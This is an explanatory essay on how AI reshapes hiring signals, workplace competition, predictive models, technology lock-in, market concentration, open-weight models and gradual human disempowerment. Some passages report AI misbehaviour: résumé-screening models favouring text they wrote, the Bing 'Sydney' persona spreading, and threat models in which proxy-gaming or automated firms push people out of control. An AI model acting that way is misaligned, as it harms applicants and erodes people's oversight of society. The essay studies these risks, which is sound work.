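Applicants for a job compete for a positional good, since only one of them can get it. Their applications also help the employer choose by signalling ability, as long as a good application takes capable people less effort than it takes others. The economist Michael Spence explained this kind of signal in 1973.

Suppose five strong and five weak applicants want a job that is worth $100 to whoever gets it. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes a strong applicant time worth $5 and a weak one time worth $50, because the weak one has to work out what the job involves. The employer picks at random among the tailored letters. Without AI, only the strong applicants write them, since a weak applicant who joined them would have a one-in-six chance at $100, which isn't worth $50 of time. With AI, a tailored letter takes no time to write, so everyone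 sends one.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A strong applicant's chance of getting the job** | 20% | 10% |
| **A strong applicant's average gain, after writing costs** | $15 | $10 |
| **A weak applicant's chance of getting the job** | 0% | 10% |
| **A weak applicant's average gain** | $0 | $10 |
| **Employer's chance of hiring a strong applicant** | 100% | 50% |

Each applicant is right to use AI whatever the others do, because it saves a strong applicant $5 and gives a weak one a chance of getting the job. But once they all use it, the employer can't tell the strong ones from the weak ones.

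In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications they attracted. A language model scored how well each application responded to the job advert, and the site recorded how long applicants spent on each one.

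Before ChatGPT, employers valued an application that was one standard deviation better tailored than another as much as a $25.67 cut in the applicant's price. This made sense, because people who spent longer on an application wrote a better-tailored one and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024 the value had fallen to $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result. When applicants used the site's own AI writing tool, the applications they spent longer on scored lower for tailoring.

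Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written applications. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The better workers couldn't make up for this by charging less, because they tended to have higher costs. Their ratings didn't help much, since ratings and other visible facts explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they got weaker workers but paid them less.

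Nobody has observed these changes in hiring. The simulation assumes that applications no longer help employers judge applicants, but real employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the April 2023 launch of the same site's writing tool. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and weaker writers improved their letters most. But they found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed, though their data end five months after the launch.

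Employers also began to rely more on applicants' records on the site, and the link between those records and employers' replies grew 22% stronger. Newcomers have no record, so AI may have made it easier for them to apply for a first job there but harder to get one. Other employers may turn to screening software instead, which can lead many of them to make the same errors.

AI can also make applications more informative. In the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), the result depends on whom AI helps more. Pitches become harder to tell apart if AI helps weak applicants a little more than strong ones, and easier if it helps strong applicants much more. The researchers had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then compared evaluators' guesses about their expertise with their real backgrounds. On average, access to ChatGPT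 increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9%. But among people from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more than others and the evaluators became more accurate, probably because poor English had been hiding some of the experts' knowledge.

### Keeping up with colleagues

The average job in Galdin and Silbert's data drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and each application had less than half its earlier chance of success. Applicants were sending more letters for about the same number of jobs.

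*Cognitive Debt* describes a similar race within a workplace. In its formula, a person's payoff is their output minus a penalty for each unit they fall below average output. When colleagues use more AI, the average rises, so someone who has changed nothing falls behind.

In a hypothetical large firm, a person who uses AI moderately finishes 110 tasks a year, and one who uses it heavily finishes 120. Heavy use also wears down skills, a loss to the person equivalent to 15 tasks. Anyone who finishes fewer tasks than average loses the equivalent of one more task for each task they fall short. If everyone uses AI moderately, each person ends up with the equivalent of 110 tasks. If everyone uses it heavily, each ends up with 105. But someone who cuts back to moderate use while the others don't ends up with only 100, because they finish 110 tasks and lose ten for being ten below the average.

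In this version, the firm has a coordination failure that the staff could escape by agreeing to cut back together. Nobody would want to break the agreement, since going back to heavy use would lower their payoff from 110 to 105. But if the firm also rewards people for beating the average, at the same rate of one task's worth for each task above it, a lone heavy user gets 115. Heavy use then gives a higher payoff whatever the others do, and the agreement falls apart. Whether staff can solve the problem by talking therefore depends on how the firm awards bonuses and promotions.

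The paper's proposed tax on AI use accounts for the arms race, but the race has little effect in the paper's own model. Everyone in the main version is identical, so nobody falls behind or incurs the penalty. The equations for how much AI each person chooses are the same as they would be without competitive pressure.

There is some evidence of such pressure in the workplace. According to Scientific American, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that staff at one American technology company took on more tasks, worked faster and worked longer hours after adopting AI, though the company hadn't required anyone to use it. Some employees gave the AI instructions during lunch and breaks. They may have been trying to keep up with one another, or they may just have been enthusiastic about a new tool.

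### What people think of colleagues who use AI

Competition pushes people to use AI, but concern for their reputation can discourage them. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. In one, 1,215 participants read about an employee who had help from AI, from a colleague or from no one, and they rated the AI user as lazier, less competent and less diligent than either of the others (Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*).

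The penalty also appears when the work is identical. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. LeadDev reports that the penalty was 6% for male authors and 13% for female authors. Since the code was the same, its quality can't explain this difference.

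According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, observers criticise people much less for using AI to write code or organise a schedule than for using it for social tasks, where they conclude that the person doesn't care enough to make the effort.

Workers expect these judgements and act on them. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort images into categories with the help of AI recommendations. The freelancers knew that an evaluator's rating would help decide who got more work at double the pay. Some evaluators saw only each worker's accuracy, while others also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose evaluators could see their switching did it less, in 26.2% of cases compared with 30.5% for the rest, to avoid looking dependent on the AI. Their accuracy was also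 lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%.

Almog had told the workers that evaluators would judge them on expected accuracy alone. That didn't help, and neither did telling them that the evaluator knew about their strong record on the site. Their fear was realistic, at least about how fellow workers would judge them. When Almog had some workers rate others, the raters marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong, even though the raters' own pay depended on choosing an accurate partner.

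The penalty may fade as more people use AI. In Reif and colleagues' third experiment, participants acted as hiring managers, and those who often used AI themselves preferred candidates who used it every day. In the fourth, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task that suited AI, such as writing personalised emails. The participants were judging strangers from short descriptions, so these experiments may exaggerate the penalty for a colleague who already has a good reputation.

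### Do experts lose authority?

Doctors' standing depends heavily on the belief that they know things other people don't. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital group, to rate a fictional doctor treating a patient with diabetes. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 when the description didn't mention AI, 4.99 when the doctor used AI to check a decision, and 3.79 when the doctor mainly relied on it. Yet the same clinicians thought AI was somewhat useful for making assessments accurate.

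Patients react in a similar way, though less strongly. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports that 1,276 adults rated a doctor's competence 4 to 7% lower if an advert said the doctor used AI, even for administrative work. In a study of 1,030 American adults, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that people were less willing to book an appointment with a family doctor, or to follow the doctor's treatment plan, if the doctor used AI than if the doctor never did. The effect was stronger among people under 45, which is some evidence against the idea that familiarity will remove the stigma. But the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs confirming.

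The same advice still seems to be valued more with a human expert's name on it. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people who were told that another online worker had written ChatGPT's advice rated it as more effective and more authentic than people who knew ChatGPT had written it. Good work done without AI may even become more valuable as it gets rarer. In field experiments reported in *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. AI had improved weaker applicants' letters, but mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about, so it didn't win them more interviews.

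So far, experts seem to lose authority when others see them relying on AI, rather than because AI output has become common. However, the studies of doctors all collected ratings of fictional people only once, and none tracked a profession's standing over several years.

Some loss of authority could be deserved. In the trial on difficult diagnoses mentioned earlier, GPT-4 alone did much better than doctors who could consult it. If patients trust a doctor who never uses AI more than one who does, they may be choosing worse care.

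### When is a loss of standing a social loss?

Someone who falls in a ranking is worse off, but someone else has moved up, so the change in rank alone doesn't show that society has lost anything. When AI helped new customer-support agents catch up with experienced ones, the experienced agents' lead shrank for a good reason: customers were getting better help from everyone else. If the system learned from the best agents' chats, those agents may deserve a share of the gains, but that is a question of bargaining power.

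Society loses overall if worse hiring decisions harm employers more than others benefit. In the example of the ten applicants, AI saves the strong ones $25 of writing time in total, but the employer now hires a weak applicant half the time. If a strong worker is worth $60 more to the employer than a weak one, the employer loses $30 on average, which is $5 more than the applicants save. If a strong worker is worth only $40 more, the employer loses $20 on average and society gains $5 overall, although the strong applicants are still worse off.

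In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the total gain to workers and employers from the market fell by 1%, and it would have fallen further if workers hadn't saved the time they used to spend writing. That loss is small compared with the change in who got the jobs. Strong workers could reasonably feel cheated, and the evidence favours them, because before ChatGPT a well-tailored application did predict a job done well. Weaker workers could reply that they had never been able to compete on writing.

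Almog's experiment is a clearer case of harm. The employer got less accurate work, and workers as a group gained no advantage from hiding their reliance on AI, because the number of places was limited. Evaluators could instead have been shown only accuracy, which would have let them choose workers without discouraging them from using AI. But an employer who can't see how much people rely on AI also can't tell who would still do well without it.

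## How do institutions and later designs adapt to the systems already in use?

When AI made polished job applications easy to write, employers on Freelancer.com began to rely more on applicants' records on the site, which newcomers don't have. This is institutional feedback, in which a deployed system changes markets, rules or habits, and those changes shape later decisions about the system. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* describes the same process around screening software, where applicants adjust their résumés, recruiters change their criteria and personnel departments rewrite their procedures. These habits and rules take months or years to change, while developers can update a model in days.

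### Predictions that change what they predict

When a bank predicts a high risk of default, it charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments push some borrowers into default. Like the bus company's forecast of quiet routes, the prediction helps make itself true. This is a case of performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which such loops stabilize.

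Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank ignored their risk when setting interest rates. For each percentage point of default risk it predicts, the bank adds interest that raises the default rate by 0.4 points. The bank trains its first model on old records, then retrains it every year on the latest ones.

| | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| **First model** | 6.0% | 8.4% |
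| **Second model** | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| **Third model** | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| **After many years** | 10.0% | 10.0% |

At 10% the bank has reached a stable point, where retraining the model on the data it has produced gives back the same model. The model's predictions are now exactly right, so an accuracy check would show no errors. Yet the extra interest causes four of every ten defaults. That doesn't prove the bank should stop charging it, because a bank that couldn't charge for risk might not lend to these people at all.

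Retraining settles in this example because each change in the prediction causes a smaller change in defaults. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this holds generally when people respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Otherwise retraining may never settle. If a traffic app predicts a jam, drivers may avoid the road and leave it empty. After retraining on the empty road, the app predicts clear traffic, so drivers return and cause the jam it first predicted.

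A stable model isn't always the most accurate one, and the most accurate one can do more harm. Suppose a school gives extra teaching to pupils it expects to pass an exam. Without any predictions, 60% of one group and 40% of another would pass. For every point a prediction is above or below 50%, the real pass rate moves a quarter of a point in the same direction. Retraining settles at 63% for the first group and 37% for the second. But predicting 70% and 30% gives the smallest average squared error, and produces real rates of 65% and 35%. These predictions are exaggerated, but they make the pupils' results easier to predict, which slightly more than offsets the error from exaggerating. A developer who searched for the most accurate model could therefore unintentionally widen the gap between the groups from 20 points to 30.

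People also make predictions to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it. Retraining can then be dangerous in a different way. If doctors treat every patient a model flags as at risk of a blood clot, few of them will get one. A model retrained on the new records could learn that such patients are at low risk, and doctors might stop treating them.

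### Sending police where the records point

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. PredPol, the best-known product, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, so a crime in one place raises the predicted risk there for a while. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what PredPol would do in Oakland, California.

"To Predict and Serve?", a study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, used police records of drug crime in Oakland in 2010. Some neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, according to the American Mathematical Society. Lum and Isaac combined a health survey with a synthetic population to estimate how many people used drugs, and found similar rates everywhere. When they ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records, it concentrated patrols in the neighbourhoods that already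 had the most records, which were disproportionately Black and Latino. They then assumed that officers would find more crime where the algorithm sent them. Adding that crime to the records moved the predictions further away from the estimated drug use.

No police force acted on these predictions. PredPol's makers told Mic that they leave out drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Others objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. HRDAG, the human rights group where Lum worked, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

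*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of red and black balls to show why the loop occurs. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the only officer to the area it represents, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

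Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because of past policing. Area A will probably keep getting about 60% of the visits indefinitely. The officer finds more crime there only because the visits are more frequent, so the records never show that the two crime rates are equal.

If the rates differ, the difference in visits grows. With a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to A and an 11% chance in B, the officer eventually goes only to B, but the drift is very slow. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B gets two-thirds of the visits only after roughly 300,000 recorded crimes.

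Larger differences between areas have a faster effect, especially if the system gradually forgets old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn model with forgetting, using Lum and Isaac's estimates for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. One area had 56.7% of the pair's estimated drug crime, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting every patrol. When they simulated PredPol's own algorithm instead, its allocations varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right share.

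Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can report crimes even where police aren't patrolling. If these reports count as much as crimes that officers find themselves, the busier Oakland area gets about 60% of patrols under the paper's formula, close to the right share. But this assumes that people in every area are equally likely to report a crime, which the researchers doubt.

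They also propose a fix that changes the software's input data but not the software itself. If officers go to an area 90% of the time, the department discards 90% of the crimes they discover there. In an area they visit 10% of the time, it discards 10%. The remaining data is proportional to the real crime rates, and in the simulations both the urn and PredPol then settled around the right shares. Departments therefore had an alternative, at least in theory, that would have helped people whom officers stop only because earlier officers patrolled the same streets.

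Evidence from real cities is thinner and less alarming. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, describes a Los Angeles study by PredPol's founders. They found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but the analysts may have been following the same skewed records. In its own analysis of 11 police departments, The Markup found that arrest rates in the targeted places were about the same on days with and without a prediction. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop, though the reporters didn't know whether officers had followed the predictions.

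### How an inferior option can win

An urn model can also describe how one technology drives out another, because each new user may make a technology more attractive to the next. Users can become locked in to one technology even if a better one exists. The standard account is the economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The next table, from that article, shows what a new user gains from each of two technologies, depending on how many people have already adopted it.

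| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology A** | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| **Technology B** | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first person chooses A because it offers 10 and B offers 4. That choice makes A slightly better for the second person, while B still offers 4, so the second person chooses A too, as does everyone after them. After 100 people have chosen A, the next person gains 20 by choosing it, but would have gained 34 from B if those 100 people had chosen B.

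If the gains rise evenly between the columns, the first 100 people get 1,495 in total from A and would have got 1,885 from B. The first 30 would have lost a combined 93 by choosing B, and the other 70 would have gained a combined 483. Everyone's choice was correct when they made it, so none of the first 30 had a reason to accept a loss by choosing B.

A small subsidy, such as 5 to anyone who adopts B, changes nothing because the first person would still gain more from A. To get B started, a government would have to pay the first 20 people about 63 in total, after which B would match A without a subsidy. If the government waited until 50 people had chosen A, it would have to pay about 207.

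In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur also considered people with different tastes. Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each would choose the other if it had more than five extra users. Buyers arrive in random order, so the lead changes at random. Sooner or later one technology gets more than five users ahead and everyone after that chooses it, so the winner depends on who happened to come early.

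### Was the keyboard a mistake?

The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, whose typewriter of the 1860s jammed when typists struck certain keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the letters to reduce the jams. By the 1890s manufacturers could prevent jams in other ways, but the industry still settled on QWERTY during that decade.

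David explained this by the spread of touch typing, which teachers had developed for QWERTY machines. Employers bought the layout that typists knew, and typists learned the layout that employers had, so each new user made QWERTY a safer choice for others. Typists also found it hard to relearn, while manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. In 1932 August Dvorak patented a layout that was supposed to be much faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists after they had worked full-time for ten days or less.

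Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis rejected this evidence. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they report that Dvorak, then a naval officer, supervised the Navy study himself, and that its design favoured his keyboard. Other studies found that the keyboard had little or no advantage. Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that large companies with many typists would have switched if the gain had been real.

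Liebowitz and Margolis also raise important objections to Arthur's table. If somebody owned technology B, they could give the first 20 users discounts worth about 63 and recover the money from later users, for whom B would be worth more than A. If people could see the whole table and expected 100 adopters, they might choose B from the start. The trap also requires the option that starts out worse to improve faster than its rival. Liebowitz and Margolis also cite home video, where Sony's Beta format had a two-year head start but VHS overtook it because VHS tapes could record for longer.

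*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* argues that persistence alone isn't a market failure. People may have chosen well and kept something durable, or made a choice that only later knowledge showed to be wrong. The market has failed only if people could have known better and had a feasible way to do better. This is similar to requiring a critic of aggregate harm to name an alternative that was available. By this standard the QWERTY story is weak, and David himself had said that one story couldn't establish how much of the world works this way.

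Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident about laws and governments, because nobody can buy a better legal system and sell access to it. This bears on AI in public offices. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that a system's recommendations gain authority from the way an organisation delegates work and writes its rules. For example, a benefits office might require caseworkers to justify any decision that departs from a risk score. Following the score is then easier, and the office can cite how often caseworkers agree with it as a reason to keep it. Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, call such steps ratchet effects, because a society can take them more easily than reverse them. They want less digital technology, but their point about reversal doesn't depend on that.

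### Making the world easier for machines

People may also change their goals to fit the systems they have, which the political theorist Langdon Winner called reverse adaptation in his 1977 book *Autonomous Technology*. Suppose a school buys software that marks essays on grammar and structure. Its teachers may start setting essays that the software marks well, and after some years they may think of good writing as whatever gets a high mark, even though no one at the school decided that originality was unimportant.

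The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described a more physical version of this adaptation, which he calls enveloping. To automate dishwashing, engineers built a box in which simple spinning arms could do the job, rather than a robot that could wash plates by hand at a sink. People now buy plates that fit the box. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), Floridi argues that people are reshaping much of the world in this way so that digital machines can work in it.

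Enveloping is often worthwhile, as it is with dishwashers. It causes harm when the adapted world no longer works for people who don't use the machine. A car park that takes payment only through an app is convenient for most drivers, but someone without a smartphone can't use it. Each car park saves money by removing its coin machine, but once they have all done so, that person has nowhere to park.

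Software may now be adapting to AI. In *LLMs Love Python* (2025), Twist, Zhang and colleagues studied which tools eight language models chose when writing code. The models overused popular libraries (packages of ready-made code) such as NumPy, including them unnecessarily in up to 48% of cases. When asked to start projects that required high performance, they chose Python 58% of the time, although other languages suited the work better. They never chose Rust, a newer language known for its speed.

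A new library has few examples online, so an assistant seldom suggests it, few people use it, and few new examples appear. This looks like the pattern in Arthur's table. In David's account of the typewriter, manufacturers changed their keyboards because typists were hard to retrain. Here the reverse happens, because programmers can change more easily than the model.

But AI may also loosen lock-in. Assistants can read a new library's documentation while they work, and they can translate old programs into another language, which makes it easier to leave an outdated language. Popular libraries also tend to have fewer undiscovered faults, so a developer who accepts an assistant's suggestion to use one may be choosing well. The study recorded what the models chose at one moment, and doesn't show that better libraries have failed as a result.

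People have started writing documents for machines to read, too. In 2024 the programmer Jeremy Howard proposed that websites add a file called llms.txt, a short guide to the site for language models. In 2025 tens of thousands of software projects adopted AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. But in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen and colleagues found that such files tended to lower the share of tasks that agents completed and raised running costs by more than 20%. They concluded that the files should contain only the few requirements an agent needs.

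Using AI to screen résumés can affect who gets a job. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, gave language models pairs of résumés with similar content and found that the models favored the versions they had written. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Applicants who suspect this have good reason to use AI, and as more do so, résumés written without it become more unusual among those the software screens. These results come from simulations, and simple changes cut the bias by more than half, so employers that test for it can reduce it.

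Text written by AI also becomes training data for later models. A 2023 review of the field, also titled *Performative Prediction*, describes a proof that retraining still stabilizes if model output makes up a small enough share of the new data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that with a larger share, repeated training on generated text can make a model lose some of the variety in human writing.

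### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI didn't cause its failure.

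AI has become very good at finding security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to repair them before attackers can use them. Each repair changes a working system, and a rushed one may break something. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching, which connects the outage indirectly to AI.

Suppose each patch has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage. An organisation that installs ten a month has about a 5% chance of at least one outage that month. If AI finds enough flaws to require sixty patches a month, the chance rises to about 26%, even though each patch is as safe as before. Having less time to test each patch would raise the chance further.

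Installing the patches may still be right, since an attacker who uses an open flaw can do far more damage than a day's outage. Organisations can't easily slow down on their own, because the AI that helps them find flaws can help attackers find the same ones. The attribution rests on one official's account of one outage, and that account gives no reason to blame AI for the grounded flights.

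## Can power concentrate, or people lose control, without anyone seizing it?

When Microsoft 365 failed in November 2026, one fault could affect many organisations because each had separately chosen the same supplier. Choices like these also give the supplier power over its customers, since it can raise prices, withdraw a product or cut someone off. It may have gained this power just by selling something people wanted.

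### How ordinary purchases concentrate supply

Developing an AI model costs a lot, but serving one more customer costs little. Suppose two suppliers each spend $2 billion a year on development and $20 a year per customer on running the model. One has 100 million customers and can cover its costs by charging $40 a year. The other has 10 million and must charge $220. A customer who picks the cheaper model saves $180 a year and has no reason to think about what happens to the other supplier. Once enough people do the same, the smaller supplier closes, and the customers who preferred its model can no longer use it.

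Using an AI model can widen its supplier's lead over competitors. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories, which keep their models on their own computers, may pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. If so, each person who corrects an answer slightly improves the model for everyone else, which gives the next customer more reason to choose the supplier that already has the most users.

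Switching suppliers is also expensive. A company that has built its software around one model must rewrite instructions, repeat tests and retrain staff before it can use another. If that costs $300,000 and the company looks two years ahead, its supplier can charge up to $150,000 a year more than a rival before switching saves money. This is lock-in, as with the typewriter keyboard, except that here somebody owns the product and can charge for it. Suppliers also decide how long a product stays available. When Anthropic retired two Claude models in 2026, applications built on them had to move to another model or stop working, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

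Open-weight models work against this concentration of power. Their developers publish the trained weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Copying a model costs little, which favours the biggest supplier while the model stays private but helps everyone else once the weights are public.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's test score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found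 a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, so the lag may be longer on work that public tests don't cover.

Even with a six-month lead, a closed supplier that overcharges will lose customers who can manage with a model about as good as its own was six months ago. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, that matching GPT-4's performance cost about $20 per million tokens (small units of text) three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but others have also found the gap small.

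### Who owns the computers

Customers have shifted their spending to open models less readily than the scores might suggest. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, had open weights in August 2026. But from May to September 2025, closed suppliers took 96% of the revenue there. Mozilla also found that 73% of large enterprises used closed AI and 57% used open models.

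Part of the reason is that a free model still needs expensive computers. Kimi K3, an earlier version of the model Raschka ranked first, is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Most organisations that want a leading open model therefore rent it from a company with a data centre.

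Few countries have much of this hardware. The New York Times reported in June 2025, using data from Oxford University researchers, that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, describes leading AI research in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) as controlled by seven big American technology companies and a handful of others, backed by banks, investors and government agencies. China's government funds its own laboratories.

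A state that wants to depend less on American suppliers can turn to open models, but the strongest are nearly all Chinese. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese trade report, Chinese models handled 4.5% of the tokens companies sent through OpenRouter in early 2025 and 63% in the first week of July 2026. These figures leave out companies that buy directly from a supplier, so the Chinese share of all business use is probably much lower.

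The United States faces the same problem from the other side. In late July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 came out, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. Each company had chosen the model that suited it, but together they formed a lobby that made a ban harder to impose.

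Open weights reduce one kind of dependence. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer or the developer's government does next, while a ministry that rents access can lose it overnight. But even the ministry that downloaded the model relies on someone to publish the next version. Meta used to publish its Llama models and has since moved to a closed one, and @IT reports that developers are taking longer to release weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. Most developers that still publish weights have government money or another business to support, such as Nvidia's chips or Alibaba's cloud service.

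Open models can keep prices down and let buyers switch suppliers without making people any harder to replace. If ten competing suppliers sell systems that do the work of clerks, soldiers and journalists, those workers lose as much influence as they would if a single company sold the systems.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in the roles that gave them that influence. The best-known version, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), does not require any AI system to rebel or deceive anyone.

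Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or refusing to buy something. But they think people have more influence, less visibly, because the systems cannot work without them. American workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies pay people because they need their work, and make what people want because people have the money to buy it.

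If AI does work more cheaply than people, the income from that work goes to whoever owns the AI. Companies would then focus more on the customers who still have money, including other automated companies. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that doesn't, much as a firm in the layoff trap loses out if it alone keeps its staff. People might live well for a long time while their share of decisions shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because automated industries outbid them.

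Culture has depended on people in a different way, because ideas needed human minds to spread. An idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts became training material, and models from other companies could then adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, but the character spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

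States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that mistreats the people its soldiers come from risks a mutiny, and a clerk who thinks a rule is cruel may apply it gently. Automated surveillance, weapons and administration would remove those limits, and every government has a reason to adopt these systems if its rivals do.

Governments can correct markets by regulating them, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between systems also works in the other direction. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to change both laws and attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If a government taxes automated companies and gives everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

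Others had described parts of this before. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, worried that machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue than the real goals behind them. A police force might reduce complaints by discouraging people from complaining. People would notice such failures and fix them, until the fixes became too complicated for anyone to design without AI. Christiano called the slow version "going out with a whimper", and expected reasonable people to disagree throughout about whether anything was wrong, because people really would be getting richer.

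In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) told stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. Automated companies trade with one another until they can operate without people, and competition to produce keeps them going. Removing one company changes little because another takes its place. Critch argued that some processes hardly depend on who carries out which part, so looking for the culprit doesn't help.

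### From wage taxes to a state that needs its citizens less

The steps are easiest to check in public finance. In a hypothetical country, workers earn $500 billion a year and companies make $250 billion in profit. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, so three-quarters of its revenue comes from wages. Then AI takes over most work. Total income doubles to $1,500 billion, but wages fall to $100 billion and profits rise to $1,400 billion.

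The finance ministry can afford one new programme costing $5 billion a year. Better schools would eventually raise wages by 5%, and new power stations for data centres would raise profits by 5%. The table shows what each would bring the treasury every year, and what a general strike would cost it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | $150 billion | $30 billion |
| Tax from profits | $50 billion | $280 billion |
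| Extra tax from better schools | $7.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Extra tax from new power stations | $2.5 billion | $14 billion |
| Tax lost in a one-month general strike | $16.7 billion | $2.5 billion |

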